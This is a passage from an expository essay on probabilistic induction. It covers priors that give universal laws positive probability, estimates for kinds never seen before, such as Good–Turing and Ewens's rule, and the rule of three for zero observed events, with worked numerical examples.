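Carnap wanted probabilities to guide science, but he also accepted that universal laws have probability zero in an infinite universe. He had defined probability in such a universe as the limit of its values in larger and larger finite ones, and for a law that limit is zero. He argued that nobody needs a law to hold universally. An engineer who relies on a law of mechanics needs it to hold for the next bridge, or for all the bridges of one career, but not for every object in the universe. Carnap called the probability that the next instance conforms to a law the law's instance confirmation. After 1,000 instances without an exception, Laplace's rule puts this probability at 99.9%.

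This answer works well for one bridge but much less well for a thousand, because the same rule gives an even chance of an exception among the next 1,001 cases. The difficulty therefore arises even when the future being considered is only about as long as the record, and Carnap's reply deals only with the infinite case.

### Haldane's rule

In 1918 Broad showed that a law about a large urn stays improbable until someone has drawn most of the balls. Many readers thought this seriously weakened the probabilistic defence of induction. Within a year Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had found a way to avoid this result. Zabell describes their proposal as a prior that gives a positive probability, before the first trial, to a chance of exactly 0 and to a chance of exactly 1.

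The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a definite rule in 1932. In its simplest version, someone gives a probability of 1/2 to the law that every instance conforms, and spreads the other half evenly over all chances between 0 and 1. If the law holds, a run of n conforming instances has a probability of 1. If there is no law, the run has a probability of 1/(n+1), as on Bayes's table. The odds on the law were even at the start, so after the run they are n + 1 to 1, and the probability of the law is

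(n + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula is the same as Laplace's, but it now gives the probability that there will never be an exception, rather than that there will be none on the next trial.

The next instance can be an exception only if there is no law. That has a probability of 1/(n+2), and an exception then has a probability of 1/(n+2) by Laplace's rule. Multiplying the two gives

1 / (n + 2)².

After ten conforming instances, the next is an exception with probability 1/144, compared with 1/12 under Laplace's rule. The gap widens over longer stretches. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/22, or 1/2, that eleven further instances will all conform. Under Haldane's rule they conform for certain if the law holds, and half the time if it does not, so the probability is

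11/12 + 1/12 × 1/2 = 23/24.

However many further instances one considers, it never drops below 11/12.

The law's prior probability need not be 1/2. If it is c, the probability that the next instance is an exception is (1 − c)/((n + 2)(cn + 1)). Haldane's paper has 1 instead of 1 − c in the numerator, which doubles the answer when c is 1/2 and gives exceptions a positive probability even when the law is certain. Wagenmakers and colleagues corrected the formula in 2023 and attributed the mistake to a typographical error.

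| Prior share of the law | Law, after 100 conforming instances | Exception on the next trial | No exception in the next 101 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0 | 0.98% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9.2% | 0.89% | 54.6% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 0.08% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 (Haldane) | 99.0% | 0.01% | 99.5% |

Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate Haldane's rule with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When they wrote, nobody had proved it, but computers had checked about 2 billion billion even numbers without finding an exception. The rule then puts the probability that the conjecture is false at about 1 in 2 billion billion. This calculation assumes that the numbers checked are a fair sample, although they are the smallest ones.

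### "Never" against "rarely"

For an event that has never happened, the universal law is that it never will. After 100 trials without the event, Haldane's rule gives it a probability of 1 in 10,404 on the next trial, while Laplace's gives 1 in 102. The choice between the rules depends on whether "never" is a serious possibility. An airline that has never had a fatal crash still flies aircraft that can crash, so its passengers have no reason to give "never" a prior probability of one half.

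The result also depends on which alternative "never" is compared with. Haldane's alternative is the flat prior, under which any long run without the event is very improbable, so such a run strongly favors "never". Suppose instead that a radiologist gives equal probability to two hypotheses about the new contrast agent: that it never causes a serious reaction, and that the prior with 0.042 virtual reactions is right. Under that prior, the probability of seeing no reactions in 167 patients was about 92%, so the record raises the probability of "never" only from 50% to 52%. With the flat prior as the alternative, the same record would have raised it to 99.4%.

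Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for cases in between. If the alternative to the law has α virtual conforming instances and one virtual exception, n real conforming instances multiply the odds on the law by n/α + 1. With α = 10, 100 instances multiply the odds by 11, compared with 101 under the flat prior. An unbroken record favors the law less when α is larger because the alternative then also predicts mostly conforming instances.

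Jeffreys answered Haldane in 1933 with a similar rule for finite populations. It gives a prior probability of one third each to "all", "none" and everything in between, which is the absence of a law. The first instance rules out either "all" or "none". In a large population, the probabilities from then on are essentially Haldane's, because the remaining law and the absence of a law started out equal. Someone who prefers to keep one half for the absence of a law can give each of the two laws a quarter. After ten instances that all agree, the probability that the next is an exception is then 1/78.

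### Hintikka's constituents

Giving a law its own share of prior probability conflicts with Johnson's sufficientness postulate, under which the mix of other colours drawn does not affect the probability of green. If "all marbles are red" has its own share, ten red marbles make the law very probable and green improbable, but a single blue marble refutes the law. In *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996), Zabell traced the zero probability of laws to this postulate. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, removing the part of the postulate that excludes laws is enough for Johnson's proof to hold with laws included.

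Hintikka had by then built a more general system, which he published in 1966. He started from general statements, whereas Carnap had started from the probability of the next instance and found that laws had probability zero.

Each basic statement, called a constituent, is a complete list of the kinds that exist. If the marbles in a bag can be red, blue or green, there are seven constituents, leaving out the empty bag: three with one colour, three with two colours and one with all three. Exactly one constituent is true, so the probability of any general claim about which colours exist is the sum of the probabilities of the constituents that make it true. For example, "There are no green marbles" is true if the bag is red only, blue only, or red and blue, so its probability is the sum of those three probabilities.

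Two parameters, lambda and alpha (α), set the probabilities. Lambda has the same role as in Carnap's formula, but the formula is applied within each constituent and covers only the kinds on that constituent's list. Alpha determines how the prior probability is divided among the constituents. When α is 0, they are all equally probable. As α grows, more of the probability goes to constituents with many kinds. When α is infinite, all of it goes to the constituent in which every kind exists, and the result is Carnap's system.

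Take α = 0, so that each of the seven constituents starts at 1/7, and let λ equal the number of kinds on the list, so that Laplace's rule holds inside each one. Ten draws are all red. The three constituents without red are now impossible. For the others, the probability of ten reds in a row is

- 1 if the bag is red only;
- 1/11 if it is red and blue, and the same if it is red and green;
- 1/66 if it has all three colours.

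The four cases started with equal probabilities, so their new probabilities are proportional to these numbers, which gives 83.5% for red only, 7.6% for each pair and 1.3% for all three. The next marble can be green in only two of the four cases, and the overall probability that it is green is 0.73%. Carnap's formula with λ = 3 gives 7.7%.

In the long run, almost all the probability goes to the simplest constituent, which lists only the colours drawn so far. The others assign some of their probability to records that did not occur. Allowing for one colour that never turns up divides the probability of the actual record by a number that grows with n.

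This depends on treating the draws as a sample. Saz and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making*, use constituents to choose which observations self-driving vehicles should share when bandwidth is short. They rule out the constituents that conflict with the evidence and treat the rest as equally probable. "Red only" would then have a probability of 1/4 whether ten red marbles had been drawn or a thousand.

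The parameter α controls how long the simplest constituent takes to become the most probable. With λ set as above, α is exactly the number of draws, all of one colour, needed to make the remaining constituents equally probable.

| α | "Red only" before any draw | After 10 reds | After 100 reds | Green next, after 10 reds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 83.5% | 98.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 71.0% | 96.1% | 1.3% |
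| 10 | 1.0% | 25% | 81.3% | 4.0% |
| Infinite (Carnap) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.7% |

Unlike Haldane's rule, the system can still give a universal law a probability above zero after the first exception. Suppose that the ten draws were 7 red and 3 blue. This rules out the law that all marbles are red, but with α = 0, the law that there are no green marbles has a probability of 6/7. The probability that all three colours are present is 1/7, so the next marble is green with probability 1/7 × 1/13, or 1.1%.

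Hintikka and his student Ilkka Niiniluoto turned this feature into an axiom in 1976. They kept exchangeability and the requirement that every sequence be possible, but let the probability of a kind depend on how many different kinds have appeared so far, as well as on its own count and the number of trials. The probability of green is 0.73% after ten reds, but 1.1% after ten trials that gave some reds and some blues, in whatever proportion.

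For three kinds, say red, blue and green, the priors that meet these axioms can be pictured on a triangle in which each point stands for a mixture of the colours. Carnap's prior spreads all its weight over the inside. Hintikka and Niiniluoto's prior also puts weight on the edges, where one colour is missing, and on the corners, where only one colour exists.

Laws that only say which kinds exist are a small part of science. The method also becomes unwieldy once the language includes relations such as "is to the left of". A language with one two-place relation and nothing else has up to 65,536 constituents, by the formula Saz and Fekri give. A second relation raises the limit to 2^65,536.

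### Solomonoff's prior

If chances of 0 and 1 each get a lump of probability, other values may deserve one too, since someone may suspect that exactly half of all ravens are black, or a third, or 1/π. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot all have lumps, because there are too many for the total to stay finite. But every number in a collection that can be listed can have one, with shares such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

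In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed listing all computer programs that could generate the observations and giving each a weight that halves with every additional binary digit of its length. A law that takes ten more digits to state therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable. A short program can print one thousand 9s in a row, while most strings of a thousand digits have no program much shorter than themselves. Every law that a computer could follow gets a probability above zero, and simple laws get the highest probabilities. These probabilities depend on the programming language.

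If a law is true and the observations come from a computable process, Solomonoff's belief in the law tends to 1. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) that it does so more slowly than any computable rate. Haldane's doubt about a law shrinks as 1/(n+2), so after enough instances Solomonoff's doubt will be larger. This is because some programs produce black ravens up to a distant trial and then a white one. If the number of that trial is easy to state, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion, the program is short, and no observation before that trial counts against it.

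Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute, and there may be no way to fix this without narrowing its scope. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had asked for an inductive logic whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities a machine could compute. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how hard it is to have both. One well-known framework gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every falsehood a probability of 0. Defining these probabilities within arithmetic would therefore define arithmetical truth, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework, based on what can be proved rather than what is true, whose probabilities are definable but still not computable. Haldane's rule and Hintikka's marbles avoid the problem only because their languages can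 express so little.

### Is the answer put in by hand?

All these remedies give the law a probability above zero before the evidence, so that the evidence can make it probable. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1922 that "pure induction avails not without some finite initial probability in favour of the generalisation". A critic can fairly ask where that initial probability comes from, and suspect that Wrinch, Jeffreys and the others assumed the answer they wanted.

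Zabell replies that leaving the law out is not neutral either. A prior probability of zero expresses certainty that the law is false, which is a far stronger opinion than a prior probability of one half. The law's prior probability also matters less as confirming instances accumulate, at least against a flat alternative. A law that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches 9% after 100 instances and 91% after 10,000.

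The objection has more force where two hypotheses fit the record equally well. Martin and colleagues adapt an example of Popper's in which all observations take place in Raleigh, North Carolina. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. Every white swan seen in Raleigh multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, so whichever was more probable at the start remains so. Popper called this result "shattering". The same is true of "the event never happens" and "the event does not happen until 2100". No record that ends before 2100 can change their relative probability, so anyone who prefers "never" is relying entirely on the prior. Solomonoff's prior gives the simpler hypothesis a higher probability, but only because it is defined to do so.

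The preference has to come from something other than the record. On Norton's account in *A Material Theory of Induction*, it would have to come from facts about the subject, which are often available. De Morgan's chemist can give a large share of the probability to a law about a new liquid's boiling point, because other pure liquids obey such laws. A birdwatcher has much less reason to do the same for "all swans are white", since colour varies within many species of bird.

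The prior probability of "never" needs grounds of the same sort. For a perpetual motion machine, physicists put it close to 1 because energy is conserved, and the long record of failed attempts adds little. For a fatal crash, it should be close to 0. Many unprecedented events lie between these cases because no principle forbids them and no example shows that they are possible. The prior is then a matter of judgement, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. After 100 trials without the event, a prior of 0.5 for "never" instead of 0.001 makes the event more than ninety times less probable on the next trial.

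## Predicting kinds of thing never seen before, from De Morgan onwards

Hintikka's constituents, like Carnap's formula, need a complete list of kinds, but a naturalist predicting which beetles she will find in an unexplored forest has no such list. Statisticians call her task the sampling of species problem, although the "species" can be any kinds of thing. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces the problem from counts of plants in the Alps, through wartime codebreaking, to the question of how many words Shakespeare knew.

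### Listed but unseen, and not listed at all

If a bag may hold red, blue and green marbles and ten draws have produced only red and blue, Carnap's formula can still give green a probability because green was listed as a possible outcome. The formula cannot do this for an outcome that nobody thought to list. Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), imagines an observer in new terrain who expects to see black crows and comes across a giant panda. The observer had never considered pandas, but had not judged them impossible and may find them quite plausible afterwards.

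Bayes' theorem revises probabilities that someone already holds, and an observer holds none for a kind of thing never seen before. Adding "anything else" to the list of kinds gives the first panda a probability, but it groups pandas with everything still undiscovered, so a second panda and a first tapir would count as the same outcome. The observer also cannot give equal probability to infinitely many conceivable kinds, because the total must be 1, and it would be infinite if each probability were above zero and zero if each were zero.

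### De Morgan's spare place

De Morgan proposed a solution in a popular book of 1838 and in an encyclopedia article that, according to Zabell (2012), in *De Morgan and Laplace*, he had written in 1836–7. It keeps one place on the list permanently spare. With t known kinds and n trials so far, the next trial brings kind i with probability (n_i + 1)/(n + t + 1), and something new with probability

1 / (n + t + 1).

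De Morgan gave no clear justification for the rule and left some doubt about what happens to t when a new kind appears. In the encyclopedia article, t is the number of kinds in the sample so far, so it grows. Zabell prefers to fix t at the number of kinds known before the first trial, because the probabilities then follow from a simple urn model. The urn starts with one ball for each known kind and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, or one of a new colour if the drawn ball was black. After n draws the urn holds n + t + 1 balls, one of which is black.

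Letting t grow makes the probability of a sequence depend on its order. Suppose that nobody knows any kinds at the start, so the first draw is certain to be new. The second draw then repeats the first kind with probability 2/3, and if it does, the third is new with probability 1/4. The pattern "two alike, then a different one" therefore has probability 1/6. The pattern "one kind, another, then the first again" has probability 1/3 × 2/5, or 2/15. Both patterns contain two of one kind and one of another, and the naturalist has no reason to think either order more likely. Zabell's urn gives both a probability of 1/6.

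### Patterns without names

Before entering the forest, a naturalist cannot assign a probability to finding a particular unknown kind of beetle, but can have an opinion about whether the second beetle will be of the same kind as the first. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes a funding agency that similarly cannot list future inventions but can ask how likely the next project is to produce something new.

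Such opinions concern partitions, which group together the trials that matched. Three draws can all match, all differ, or include a matching pair and an odd one out, which can come first, second or third. A random partition is exchangeable if any two patterns with the same group sizes have the same probability. The three patterns with a pair are then equally probable. With no kinds known in advance, Zabell's urn gives each of these patterns probability 1/6, three draws of the same kind 1/3, and three different kinds 1/6.

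In 1978 the English mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for these partitions. While de Finetti's theorem describes a sequence as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, Kingman's describes a partition using a paintbox, which is a list of each kind's share, largest first. The shares may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that a draw brings a kind never seen before or afterwards. If the draws can go on without limit, every exchangeable random partition is a mixture of paintboxes.

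A kind that has appeared once will therefore either never appear again or appear infinitely often. Zabell thinks this would not have surprised Price, who drew no conclusion about recurrence from the first throw of an unknown die.

### From a long list to no list

Kingman's theorem allows any mixture of paintboxes, so someone still has to choose a prior over them. One choice comes from letting the list in Johnson's formula grow. Suppose there are t kinds with equal shares, of which k have appeared. The kinds not yet seen then have a combined probability of

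λ(t − k)/t ÷ (n + λ).

With λ = 1 and five kinds seen in 20 draws, the probability that the next draw brings a new kind is 2.4% for a list of ten kinds and 4.7% for a list of a thousand. As the length of the list, t, grows without limit and λ stays fixed at a value θ (theta), this probability approaches θ/(n + θ), and the probability of drawing a known kind i approaches n_i/(n + θ).

With θ = 1, this is De Morgan's rule for someone who knows no kinds in advance. Zabell concludes that the rule is far from arbitrary, since it follows from a natural prior for ignorance about kinds. This argument supports the form of the rule better than it supports setting θ to 1. Someone with θ = 10 has beliefs with the same symmetries but gives a new kind a probability of 33% after 20 draws.

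The geneticist Warren Ewens discovered the corresponding formula for whole samples in 1972, while studying variants of genes that arise by mutation. If a_1 kinds appear once, a_2 twice and so on, the sample has probability

n! / (θ(θ+1)…(θ+n−1)) × the product, over every r, of θ^(a_r) / (r^(a_r) × a_r!).

For three draws with θ = 1, the probability that exactly two are of the same kind is 6/6 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, which matches the total for the three possible patterns, each with probability 1/6.

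In an influential ecological theory, each community has a "fundamental biodiversity number", which *A Bayesian theory for estimation of biodiversity* (2025) identifies with θ. A sample of a given size should contain more species when θ is larger, but the expected number of species grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. With θ = 1, it is 7.5 after 1,000 draws and about 14 after a million. The 2025 paper therefore extends the approach to other growth rates, including one in which the number of species grows with the square root of the sample size.

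### When discoveries promise more discoveries

Under Ewens's rule, the probability of a new kind depends only on the number of draws. After 20 draws with θ = 1, it is 4.8% whether the naturalist has found one species or twenty. Most people would expect more discoveries in a forest where the naturalist had found twenty. Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues (2017), in *Sufficientness postulates for Gibbs-type priors and hierarchical generalizations*, make the same objection using 900 samples of vaginal bacteria. A version of the rule for several populations would give every sample the same probability of yielding a new species next, because the samples were the same size, although some were plainly more diverse than others.

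In 1997 Zabell derived a more flexible rule by adapting Johnson's sufficientness postulate to an open list. The partition is exchangeable, and three further assumptions apply:

- every pattern of matches is possible;
- the probability of a new kind depends only on the number of draws, n, and the number of kinds found, k;
- the probability of a known kind depends only on n and on how often that kind has appeared.

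Once at least two kinds have appeared, the next draw must bring a new one with probability

(θ + kd) / (θ + n),

and known kind i with probability (n_i − d)/(θ + n). Here d is a discount between 0 and 1, which the rule takes from the count of each known kind and adds to the chance of something new. If the probability of a new kind depends on n alone, d is 0 and the result is Ewens's rule.

Pitman (1995), in *Exchangeable and partially exchangeable random partitions*, had studied the random partitions behind the two-parameter rule. Statisticians often name the prior after Jim Pitman and Marc Yor. A positive discount d matters a lot in the long run, because the number of kinds grows roughly as n to the power d. With d = 0.5 and θ = 1, the expected number is about 69 after 1,000 draws and 2,255 after a million.

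When all the draws so far have matched, Zabell's assumptions allow extra probability for another match. This amounts to giving "everything here is of one kind" its own prior probability, much as Haldane's rule does. Ruling out this extra probability requires one more assumption, that a second kind is certain to turn up eventually.

Discovering a new kind of thing should perhaps not change the relative probabilities of the kinds already known. If one known beetle species is twice as likely as another to be seen next, finding a third seems no reason to change that ratio. Economists call this principle "reverse Bayesianism". Schipper shows that De Morgan's, Ewens's and the two-parameter rule all satisfy it, although exchangeability of partitions does not guarantee it.

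### Good and Turing's estimate

Another approach does without a prior over the shares. Alan Turing developed it while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good, then Turing's statistical assistant, published it in 1953. If f_1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the estimated probability that the next draw brings a new kind is

f_1 / n.

Suppose 20 draws have produced five kinds, with counts of 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1. If all orders of the draws were equally likely, each draw had the same chance of coming last. The last draw produced a new kind only if it was one of the two draws whose kinds appeared once. Given these counts, the probability of that is 2/20, or 10%. Good and Turing's estimate uses the same figure for the probability that the next draw will produce a new kind.

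Good and Turing's estimate uses information that the two-parameter rule ignores. If the counts had been 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the rule would have given the same answer, because n and k would not have changed, but Good and Turing's estimate would have fallen from 10% to zero. Five kinds seen four times each may be the whole list, but zero is too confident after 20 draws. If the 20 draws had all been of different kinds, the estimate would have been 100%, which is also too confident. The observed frequency of an event can likewise be too extreme, at zero or 100%, after only a few draws.

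The method also estimates the combined probability of all kinds seen exactly r times as (r + 1)f_(r+1)/n. For the sample of 20, this gives absurd results. The two kinds seen once get zero, because no kind was seen twice, and the other three known kinds also get zero. The remaining 90% goes to kinds seen two, four or nine times, but the sample has no such kinds. In practice, statisticians smooth the counts before using this part of the method.

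### One sample and four answers

For the counts 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the methods give the following probabilities for the next draw.

| Method | Something new | The commonest kind | Each kind seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan, t = 5 | 3.8% | 42.3% | 7.7% |
| Ewens, θ = 1 | 4.8% | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Good and Turing | 10% | – | – |
| Pitman and Yor, d = 0.5, θ = 1 | 16.7% | 45.2% | 2.4% |

Although the data are the same, the highest estimate for something new is more than four times the lowest. De Morgan's estimate is lower than Ewens's because De Morgan adds a virtual sighting for each of the five known kinds, which leaves a smaller share for a sixth.

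The larger gap, between the Ewens and Pitman–Yor figures, comes from different assumptions about how fast kinds accumulate. Before any draw, Ewens's rule with θ = 1 predicts an average of 3.6 kinds in 20 draws, and the Pitman–Yor rule with these settings predicts 8.3. The actual number was five. Choosing θ so that Ewens's rule predicts five kinds gives θ = 1.8 and an 8.3% chance that the next draw is a new kind.

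The sample is about 2.3 times as probable under Ewens's rule with θ = 1 as under the Pitman–Yor rule, which is only weak evidence for Ewens's rule. A person who began with equal confidence in both would also end up with a probability of 8.3% that the next draw is a new kind. A much longer record could show which rule fits better, since the expected number of kinds in 1,000 draws is 7.5 under Ewens's rule and 69 under the Pitman–Yor rule.

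Good and Turing's 10% is close to these compromises, and it also fits into the Pitman–Yor family. If θ is 0 and the discount d is the share of known kinds that have appeared only once, here 2/5, the Pitman–Yor rule gives 5 × 0.4/20, or 10%. The two estimates agree exactly for any sample that contains some kinds seen once and some seen more often. Good and Turing's method therefore amounts to setting the discount from the data, which is sensible for a large sample but risky for one with only two kinds seen once.

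*NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery through AI, cites standard results showing that the estimate's error is on the order of 1/√n for n draws. For 20 draws, that is about 0.22, more than twice the estimate itself.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, try to correct for this. In their example, a language model was asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It gave 15 answers with six different meanings, three of which occurred only once. Good and Turing's estimate of the chance that the next answer has a new meaning is therefore 3/15, or 20%. One singleton fewer would have made it 13%, and one more 27%. The correction moves the estimate towards 50%, and does so more strongly when more of the probability seems to rest on singletons.

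In the example, the correction raises the estimate to 20.4%. This is closer to the true value, which the researchers assumed to be 21%, but the correction would have increased the error if they had assumed 15%. The researchers also ran 360 experiments on artificial populations and on words from Shakespeare and Google's book collection. The corrected estimate was more stable where samples were small and singletons common, but on artificial data overall it did about as well as Good and Turing's. With the settings they used throughout, the correction would raise the 10% for the sample of 20 to 10.5% at most, which is a small change compared with the range of 3.8% to 16.7% across methods.

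### Corbet's butterflies

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Corbet had trapped 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on.

Fisher gave an answer, which Good and George Toulmin improved in 1956. Their formula comes from considering one species at a time. Suppose that a species turns up m times on average in a period as long as the first expedition, and that the second expedition is x times as long. The probability of missing the species on the first trip and catching it on the second is

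e^(−m) × (1 − e^(−mx)) = e^(−m) × (mx − (mx)²/2! + (mx)³/3! − …).

The value of m is unknown, but e^(−m) m^i/i! is the probability of catching the species exactly i times on the first trip. Added up over all species, these probabilities give the expected number caught i times, and the table supplies the observed number, f_i. The forecast is therefore

x f_1 − x² f_2 + x³ f_3 − …

For a single further draw, the first term is Good and Turing's estimate and the other terms are negligible. For two more years in Malaya, x is 1 and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, which comes to 75 new species. For one more year, x is 1/2 and the forecast is 45.

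If x is greater than 1, the powers of x grow so fast that the terms for the common species dominate the sum. For the same table, the formula gives 8,388 new species in four more years, although the table contains only 435 species. For the sample of 20, it gives 3 new kinds in the next 20 draws and −980 in the next 40.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In 1976 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted found a way to control the later terms. It worked well in practice, but nobody could prove how accurate it was. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu provided a guarantee of accuracy in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). Stopping the sum after a fixed number of terms does not work, because for some populations the last term kept is far too large. But the error changes sign from one stopping point to the next, so averaging over randomly chosen stopping points cancels much of it.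 Efron and Thisted's method is a special case of this averaging.

The proof measures the squared error relative to the largest possible number of new kinds, one for every further draw, and considers the least favourable population. The error is then at most about n^(−1/x). Orlitsky and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better, because for large x the error of any method is at least about n^(−c/x), where c is a constant. For a given accuracy, the largest x that allows a reliable forecast is therefore proportional to the logarithm of n. To double x, the naturalist must square the size of the first sample, for instance from 1,000 specimens to a million.

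Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, strengthens the case for Good and Toulmin's formula when the second expedition is no longer than the first. Among methods that respect certain symmetries, only theirs has a better guarantee than always predicting zero. One of these symmetries is that, for two expeditions to places with no species in common, a method should forecast the same total whether it is applied to their tables separately or pooled. Eriksson also shows how to attach justified margins of error to the formula, which had been an open problem, and gives a new method for somewhat longer forecasts.

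Forecasts beyond the logarithmic limit need an assumption about the rare kinds, usually that the number of kinds grows as a power of the sample size. Eriksson estimates the power as the share of known kinds that have appeared only once. This share is 0.4 for the sample of 20, so the forecast for 80 further draws is 5 × (5^0.4 − 1), or 4.5 new kinds. Ewens's rule with θ = 1 gives 1.6, and the Pitman–Yor rule with d = 0.5 gives 8.4.

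The total number of kinds is harder still to estimate. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993), in *Estimating the Number of Species*, reviewed more than 120 works on the problem and found no method best overall. However many kinds have appeared, a large number of very rare ones may remain. Adding a thousand beetle species to a forest, each accounting for one beetle in ten billion, would barely change the samples drawn from it. The rules of Ewens and of Pitman and Yor do not solve this, because both assume that the number of kinds is infinite.

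### The same forest, and an unknown beetle

All these forecasts assume that later draws come from the same source as the earlier ones. Corbet's 75 species are a forecast for two more years of the same trapping in Malaya, which does not cover Borneo, or Malaya after the forest has gone. *NOVA* makes this point about AI systems that generate candidate discoveries. Good and Turing's estimate gives the probability that the present system's next output will differ from those in the current batch, but a retrained system may behave differently. The estimate also counts invalid outputs, so a high probability of something new does not imply a high probability of a discovery.

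The draws must also be sufficiently independent. Butterflies of one species tend to gather in the same places, so Eriksson argues that it is more plausible to treat each day's catch as a separate draw than to treat each butterfly as one. Many of the results still hold after this change if there is a limit to how many species can be caught in one day. Without a limit, prediction can become hopeless. If all the unknown animals live in one cave, an expedition will find either all of them or none, and nobody can tell from records made outside the cave how many there are.

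These methods cannot predict what the new thing will be, because a partition records only which draws were of the same kind. Schipper suggests that researchers who study threats to civilisation could use such rules to express beliefs about future novelties, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of human invention as drawing balls from an urn. The rules could give the probability that the next ball has a new colour, but not the probability that the invention it represents is dangerous.

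Suppose an air safety regulator has sorted 20 incidents into five causes, with counts of 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The chance that the next incident has a cause not yet on record is between about 4% and 17%, depending on the method. That estimate covers any new cause, from a faulty coffee machine to a crack that runs through every wing in the fleet. The probability of the crack in particular is some fraction of that 4% to 17%, and engineers have to supply the fraction.

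## What zero events in n trials show, 1983 to 2026

A surgeon who has never lost a patient may want to know how high the true risk could still be. In 1983 the Canadian statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave doctors a simple way to estimate this in the paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After n trials without an event, the upper 95% limit on the event's probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

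### Where the three comes from

If an event has chance p on each trial, n independent trials will all pass without it with probability (1−p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1−p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1−p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After ten trials this approximation gives 30% and the exact answer is 25.9%, but after 1,000 trials both are 0.30%. For a 99% limit, the 3 becomes 4.6.

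Hanley and Lippman-Hand made up the example of the new contrast agent, with no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives a limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. This result therefore does not show that the new agent is as safe as the old one. Lowering the limit to 0.15% would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the warning for surgeons, some of whom were reporting endoscopic series with no deaths or even no complications. They recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 6%, but not a rate of 5%.

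The 95% describes the method, not the probability that the risk lies below the limit. If the risk were above 1.8%, fewer than 5% of groups of 167 patients would be free of reactions. Calculating a probability for the risk itself requires a prior. A uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the risk is below about 3/(n+1), which is almost the same limit. Winkler and colleagues also tried priors centred on the old agent's risk and given the weight of 1 to 5,000 virtual patients. With these priors, the 95% limit was never above 0.4%.

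### Using the limit in further calculations

A limit that errs on the high side can mislead anyone who uses it as an estimate. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. Hers was the first positive result, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her disorder affects about 4 babies in a million, and the test detects nearly all of them.

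The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. At that rate, about 231 healthy babies in a million would test positive alongside the 4 sick ones, so a baby who tested positive would have less than a 2% chance of being sick. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and his co-authors chose a prior with one virtual false positive in 1,000 virtual tests. The predictive probability of a false positive was then 1/14,000, or about 71 babies in a million, and the probability that the girl was sick was 5.3%. Using the rule of three's cautious upper limit as the error rate would have understated that probability about threefold.

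*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism. If ten parts of a machine have each passed 1,000 tests, adding their limits gives 3%, while uniform priors for the ten parts give a 95% limit of about 1.6% on the total. Limits can also mislead when compared with observed frequencies. A treatment with no deaths in 100 patients has a limit of 3%, and one with a single death in 100 has an observed frequency of 1%, so comparing these figures makes the second treatment look safer.

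Some writers have also taken 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in the next n trials. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, object that the rule limits the expected number, which the actual number can exceed by chance. Under a uniform prior and for large n, the probability of no events in the next n trials is about 1/2, of one event 1/4, of two 1/8, and so on. The probability of three or fewer is 93.75%, just short of 95%, so they suggest a limit of four.

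### Zero events under three priors

To make a decision about the next trial, an analyst needs a probability rather than an upper limit, and the usual priors for expressing ignorance give different probabilities. The Haldane prior adds no virtual trials. It has the same author as Haldane's rule for laws but is otherwise unrelated to it.

| Prior | Next trial, after 0 in 10 | Next trial, after 0 in 1,000 | 95% limit, after 0 in 10 | 95% limit, after 0 in 1,000 |
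|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1/(n+2) | 8.3% | 0.10% | 23.8% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, 0.5/(n+1) | 4.5% | 0.05% | 17.1% | 0.19% |
| Haldane | 0 | 0 | – | – |

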